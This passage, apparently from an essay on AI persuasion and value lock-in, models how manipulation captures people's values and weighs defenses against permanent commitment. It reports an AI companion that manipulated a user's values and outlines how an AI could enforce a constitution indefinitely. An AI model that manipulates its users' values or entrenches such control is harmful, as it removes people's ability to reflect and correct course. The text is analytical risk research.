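| Control of the channel | The manipulator runs the only AI that the person consults | Another person or AI sees the conversation and can object |
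| Quality of the models | The defender can't find the flaws in the attacker's case | The defender spots flaws that the user would miss, even if it is weaker than the attacker |
| Number of attempts | Failed attempts cost nothing | A failed attempt may end the contact |
| Checking | Nobody learns who was right | The person can verify the claim or soon sees the result |

The number of attempts matters less than what happens after a failure. Suppose each attempt to change someone's mind has a 1 percent chance of success. With 300 attempts, the manipulator succeeds about 95 percent of the time. But if the target notices 5 percent of the failed attempts and leaves for good after noticing one, the manipulator's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 17 percent, no matter how many attempts it has planned. Real targets are more forgiving than this. In the quiz, people who caught Claude still followed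 it most of the time. An operator with a supply of new accounts can also start again after each failure, which is another reason to make fake accounts expensive.

Most of the conditions that favor defenders are present when a stranger makes a fraudulent investment offer. The target can show the offer to an advisor, the advisor can check the figures, and one exposed lie is usually enough for the target to turn it down. Hannah's companion had most of the advantages on the attacker's side. It talked with her alone every evening, it lost nothing when a joke fell flat, and no result could have shown her that she was wrong to care less.

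Control of the channel can also determine the other three conditions. Whoever runs the assistant chooses the model, decides how often it tries to persuade the user, and influences whether the user sees a correction. For this reason, Barnes thought there was probably a point of no return. Trustworthy filters can protect people who adopt them before powerful persuasion arrives. But if persuasive systems become common first, the companies or governments that control them could take over any later effort to certify which AI is truthful.

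## Whether the defenses remove the case for lock-in

A defense can be better than value lock-in without stopping all manipulation. Manipulated people can recover as long as their values can still change, but lock-in prevents recovery as well as further manipulation. The comparison therefore depends on how often people recover and how flawed a society's values are when they are locked in.

### Capture and recovery

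A simple model shows the trade-off. Call people captured if manipulation has changed their values in a way they would have rejected beforehand, as it did with Hannah. Each year, manipulators capture a share q of everyone else, and a share r of captured people recover. If the captured share is c this year, next year it will be

c + q(1 − c) − rc.

If people's values are captured at rate q and recover at rate r, the captured share of the population settles at q/(q + r), where captures and recoveries balance. If both rates are 10 percent, half the population ends up captured. The 10 percent figures are assumptions, because nobody appears to have measured either rate for values.

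Lock-in sets both rates to zero. If 5 percent of people are captured on the day, 5 percent stay captured forever. That sounds much better than half, and on this measure alone early commitment wins whenever the current share is below the long-run one. But people can also be wrong without any manipulation. Suppose that a share m of uncaptured people hold values they would give up after honest discussion, and that all of them eventually do so if values stay open. Lock-in preserves their mistakes too, so it does better only if

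0.05 + 0.95m < q/(q + r).

| Capture per year (q) | Recovery per year (r) | Captured in the long run | Lock-in does better if m is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 47% |
| 5% | 10% | 33% | 30% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% | 21% |
| 5% | 30% | 14% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 90% |

In the long run, only the ratio of the capture rate to the recovery rate matters, so doubling the recovery rate helps as much as halving the capture rate. Yet nearly all the tests of wardens, warnings and labels measured whether people gave in to manipulation, and hardly any tested ways to help them recover. Costello and colleagues did test corrections, but of beliefs rather than values.

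A defense that slows both rates equally doesn't change the share of people captured in the long run, so halving both still leaves half the population captured. An AI assistant with a fixed pull toward its user's past values has nearly the same effect, because it resists honest corrections as much as manipulation. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such assistants could cause "double stagnation". The assistants make their users slower to change, the users then change their institutions more slowly, and those institutions shape both people and AI systems. These delays compound, especially when the assistants slow people with many connections, so a society could drift toward lock-in without anyone choosing it.

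### When early commitment wins

In the model, early commitment is the better choice if recovery is close to zero, defenses decay as AI improves, and present values are mostly sound. All three conditions are plausible enough to take seriously.

Captured people may never look for a way back, since most, like Hannah, will feel that nothing is wrong. In the past, some of the recovery came from new generations, because children do not simply copy their parents' values. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how advanced technology could end this. Rulers might live indefinitely, and parents might choose their children's preferences. A zealot might edit their own mind so that no evidence could shake their faith. The recovery rate might then fall to 1 percent a year or less, as in the last row of the table.

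Defenses could also appear to work for years and then fail. Suppose they hold capture to 5 percent and raise recovery to 30 percent, which puts the captured share on course for 14 percent. If each new generation of AI then halves recovery, after three generations the share is on course for 57 percent.

A captured majority could vote to make its new values permanent. With capture at 10 percent a year and recovery at 5 percent, captured people grow from 5 percent of the population to a majority in the ninth year. A society that chooses not to lock in its own values might therefore have someone else's locked in. MacAskill observes that leaving values open can seem "morally reckless" because a fascist regime might one day take over.

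Supporters of early commitment could lock in only a short list of values that almost everyone accepts, such as opposition to torture and slavery. If only 2 percent of people were mistaken about those values, lock-in would do better in every row of the table.

They can also doubt that open discussion corrects mistakes. In comments on the EA Forum, Wei Dai argues that the vast majority of people lack the cognitive capacity and philosophical tradition needed to reflect well on their values. AI may not help, because it could become much better at manipulating people than at philosophy. If open discussion corrected only half of people's mistakes, the threshold in the third row would rise from 21 to 35 percent. Dai does not conclude that people should lock in their values, though, and would prefer to pause AI development while people learn to do philosophy better.

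No experiment has ruled this out, because none has tracked the recovery of people's values over years. But earlier generations were often wrong to think their values were sound. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that AI systems trained in the 1960s would have had worse moral defects than today's, and that many people at the time would have seen no problem. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) reasons that if he is more right than earlier generations, later ones may well be more right than he is. If most people today see nothing wrong with battery cages, lock-in would do to a whole society what the companion did to Hannah.

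A short list of nearly universal values avoids much of this risk, but it also protects much less. It leaves out contested values, such as Hannah's concern for hens, and manipulators have the most to gain where people disagree.

### How long a lock-in could last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in by how much it narrows the possible futures, which makes it a matter of degree. Before a global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterward, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it.

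Forethought summarizes how their method could work:

1. A dominant country or alliance writes a constitution and trains an advanced AI whose goal is to enforce it.
2. It puts the AI in charge of the country, or builds its police and military robots to obey the constitution and consult the AI in disputed cases.
3. It stores copies of the AI in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy them all.
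4. As later versions learn and change, it restarts the original to check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton how to read the US Constitution.

Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that the other's police and military AI was loyal to the treaty.

This partly answers Hanson's objection that software rots, because an unchanged original can check its successors. The original would still have to apply its constitution to inventions and situations its drafters never imagined.

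The method also locks in what institutions do, but not what people care about. A constitution could protect hens forever while AI companions talked every citizen out of caring about them. To eliminate capture, the enforcing AI would have to control what people hear or edit what they want, which would make it a greater threat to their minds than most of the manipulators it was guarding against.

If a lock-in could last that long, the case for waiting is stronger wherever recovery is possible. With both rates at 10 percent, a year's delay raises the captured share from 5 to 14 percent, but the newly captured people may still recover. A society could not recover from a mistake in a constitution that enforced itself indefinitely.

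### Manipulating the decision to lock in

An early lock-in has to happen at a particular time, and manipulators would concentrate their efforts just before it. If 10 percent of captured people recover each year, a manipulator keeps each of them for ten years on average, but the influence gained by capturing someone just before a lock-in would be permanent. Manipulators would therefore have reason to spend much more at that point, and the capture rate would probably rise when it could do the most damage.

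Manipulators could also use methods whose effects soon fade. AI's effect on policy opinions mostly fades within a year, which gives some protection in ordinary politics because voters can reverse a decision they regret. But if the decision is permanent, the effect only has to last until the vote. If 48 percent of voters already favored a particular lock-in, a manipulator would have to win over slightly more than 2 percent of voters for one day.

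A quick decision would give manipulators less time to prepare, but it would also give everyone else less time to notice them. A slow decision would give both groups more time. With both rates at 10 percent, a five-year constitutional convention would start with 5 percent of people captured and end with 35 percent. A small committee could work faster, but manipulators would have fewer people to persuade.

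People with manipulated values would support lock-in as sincerely as anyone else. If a meat producer had paid for Hannah's companion, its best next step might be to campaign for early commitment. It could even argue, accurately, that AI threatens to change what people care about.

### Whose values to fix

MacAskill notes that a fascist could equally call it reckless to risk a return to liberal democracy. The argument for early commitment gives every side the same reason to act first and does not favor the side with better values.

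Forethought gives a historical example of how much can depend on timing. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. If either queen had owned an AI that could enforce her laws forever, England's official religion would have depended on who got the AI first.

The people best placed to lock in everyone's values may be the wrong people to choose them. MacAskill expects that a global dictator would be more likely than the average person to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictator would also face no pressure to justify their moral views against opposing arguments.

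Agreement might not solve the problem. In one of Tomašev and colleagues' results, a whole population's values converge on a consensus that suits most or all of its groups badly. On an anti-realist view, no moral facts could settle whose values deserved to win, so people would have to find a procedure they all accept. Finding one would take deliberation that early commitment would cut short.

### Competition by AI, deliberation by people

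In 2021 Christiano proposed a way to protect people's values without locking them in. He separated deliberation, in which people work out what they want and try to settle their disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition can change people's values for reasons they would reject, because it rewards whichever attitudes help them win. One remedy would be to stop all competition until everyone had finished deliberating. Christiano thought this would be very hard to arrange, because it would require halting any economic development that could give someone an advantage later.

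Instead, people could let AI systems compete for them. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how the world should be. Each has an AI that earns money, gathers resources and keeps its owner safe while Alice and Bob take as long as they need to think and talk. Once they know what they want, they tell their AI systems how to use what the systems have gained. If the systems protect them well enough, the competition should have little effect on their conclusions.

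This requires AI systems that reliably do what their owners want. It also assumes, as Christiano had described two years earlier, that a group of people can use their own AI to copy anything a similarly sized AI with goals of its own can do to gain influence over the long-term future, and can decide later what to use that influence for. If people start with 99 percent of the world's resources, they should then end up with about 99 percent of the influence.

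Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail, two of which involve persuasion. First, if Alice's AI serves whatever Alice wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing what she wants. Second, if simple ideologies are easier to spread than subtle values, people with subtle values cannot copy the strategy of people who spread simple ideologies.

Christiano admitted in 2021 that persuasion does not fit neatly into either deliberation or competition. Alice and Bob have to talk to learn from each other, and every conversation gives each of them a chance to mislead the other. They could also feel pushed to make themselves smarter as fast as possible for fear of manipulation, even though both would prefer to go slowly. They could deliberate separately and meet again later, but by then one might have decided to deceive the other. They could also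 agree early on to rule out some kinds of manipulation. Christiano expected the result to be messy and did not expect to separate deliberation from competition completely.

In the capture-and-recovery model, the plan would lower capture without lowering recovery, as long as people kept talking to others they could trust. This is the plan's main advantage over lock-in, but also its most doubtful part. Hannah and Ruth could keep arguing about hens only if each had good reason to believe that the other wrote her own letters.

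### How much value bad deliberation could lose

Even people who are well protected from manipulation may deliberate badly. Competition limits this somewhat, because a community whose habits of argument lead it to absurd conclusions normally loses ground to others. Christiano found it somewhat frightening to give up that check, but still favored the plan overall.

Dai, in reply, wondered whether deliberation had progressed only because of competition. Much of today's standard for good reasoning came from the European Enlightenment. Dai argued that this standard spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted it to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. Without competitive pressure, standards of reasoning might drift at random, as fashions in clothing do.

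Dai guessed that bad deliberation would lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10 percent would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent to mistakes that are harder to avoid. Dai pointed to a recent decline in public reasoning, citing acquaintances who had become certain of election fraud and could not be talked out of it. Christiano saw little evidence that such declines become permanent.

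Dai's higher figure includes the losses from people who accept bad ideas and then ask their AI systems to lock those ideas in, so it does not clearly support early commitment. Christiano similarly thought that most of his first 10 percent came from the ability to lock in a poor view. Both therefore count premature lock-in as a way deliberation could fail.

Christiano was most inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. Such a rule might stop someone from making themselves permanently unable to doubt their religion or party. He acknowledged that this would be paternalistic. He thought totalitarianism accounted for a small minority of the risk, so his concern extended beyond dictators. In the model's terms, the restrictions would keep the recovery rate from falling to zero, even among people who had chosen their commitments freely.

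### Partial commitments

A society could also commit itself to only some values, or only for a limited time. Such a commitment is a defense if it makes manipulation harder and leaves people able to change course, but it is a small lock-in to the extent that it stops them from changing course.

| Commitment | A defense if | A small lock-in if |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedures | They protect ways of finding and correcting mistakes, such as free debate | They settle in advance whose interests count |
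| Expiry dates | The rule lapses unless people freely renew it | The rule gives its supporters control over the renewal |
| Waiting periods | They delay decisions that are hard to reverse | They delay the repeal of earlier decisions for just as long |
| Supermajorities | A rule needs one to become permanent | A rule needs one for its repeal |

Procedures contain values, so fixing procedures also fixes some values, even if it seems more neutral than fixing values directly. For example, a constitution that gives a vote only to adult humans excludes animals. An EA Forum post, *questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment*, asks whether societies must lock in some "meta-values", for coherence or to protect things that everyone values. The best candidate is probably the freedom to hear and make objections, because without it people would have trouble discovering that they had locked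 in the wrong thing.

Expiry dates let people commit before they are sure. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines that the country leading in AI pauses its most advanced development for one month. Its leaders might then decide they need another month, and later several more. Similarly, a world convention with one month to write a constitution could adopt a temporary one for a year and then renegotiate. A short pause is easier to achieve than a long one, and the people who decide on each extension know more than those who decided on the first pause.

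Jacob Watts replied in a comment on the essay that a series of longer- and longer-lasting constitutions could itself gradually lead to lock-in. MacAskill calls this danger "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40.

An expiry date can fail to prevent lock-in if a rule's supporters use each term to make the next renewal more likely. Suppose a ten-year rule has a 50 percent chance of renewal each time it expires. It has only a 3 percent chance of surviving five renewals and will almost certainly lapse eventually. But if its supporters halve the chance of non-renewal each term, from 50 percent to 25, then 12.5 and so on, the rule has a 29 percent chance of lasting forever.

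A pause in AI development is less likely to lock in people's values than a temporary constitution, because it slows persuasive AI and leaves the debate open. MacAskill expects later decisions about extending the pause to benefit from much better AI advice. Wei Dai fears that AI may by then be better at making bad ideas sound plausible than at making progress on questions of value. Dai therefore wants a pause now as well as later ones, since the first could create the institutions and precedents that the others would need.

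Waiting periods work best against persuasion that fades. Suppose manipulators raise support for a permanent rule from 45 to 55 percent just before a vote, and the rule needs a second vote several months later. If about 85 percent of the effect fades, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, support will fall to between 46 and 47 percent by the second vote, and the rule will fail. Manipulators could keep up the pressure until then, but that would cost more and give others more time to expose them.

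Supermajority requirements protect existing rules, good or bad. If repeal requires two thirds of the vote, slightly more than a third of voters can keep a bad rule forever. When the rates of capture and recovery both start at 10 percent and defenses halve the capture rate, the captured share of voters settles at 33 percent, just short of what is needed to block repeal. Applying the two-thirds requirement only to making a rule permanent would let the same minority block a lock-in without letting it preserve one.

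A rule against lock-in is the hardest defense to classify. If an ordinary majority can repeal it, a captured majority may do so and then lock in its own values. If nobody can repeal it, the rule is a permanent commitment, much as MacAskill's "lock-in paradox" implies. A reasonable compromise would require two votes for repeal, several years apart, with open debate in between. But that would stop a captured majority only if enough of its members recovered before the second vote.
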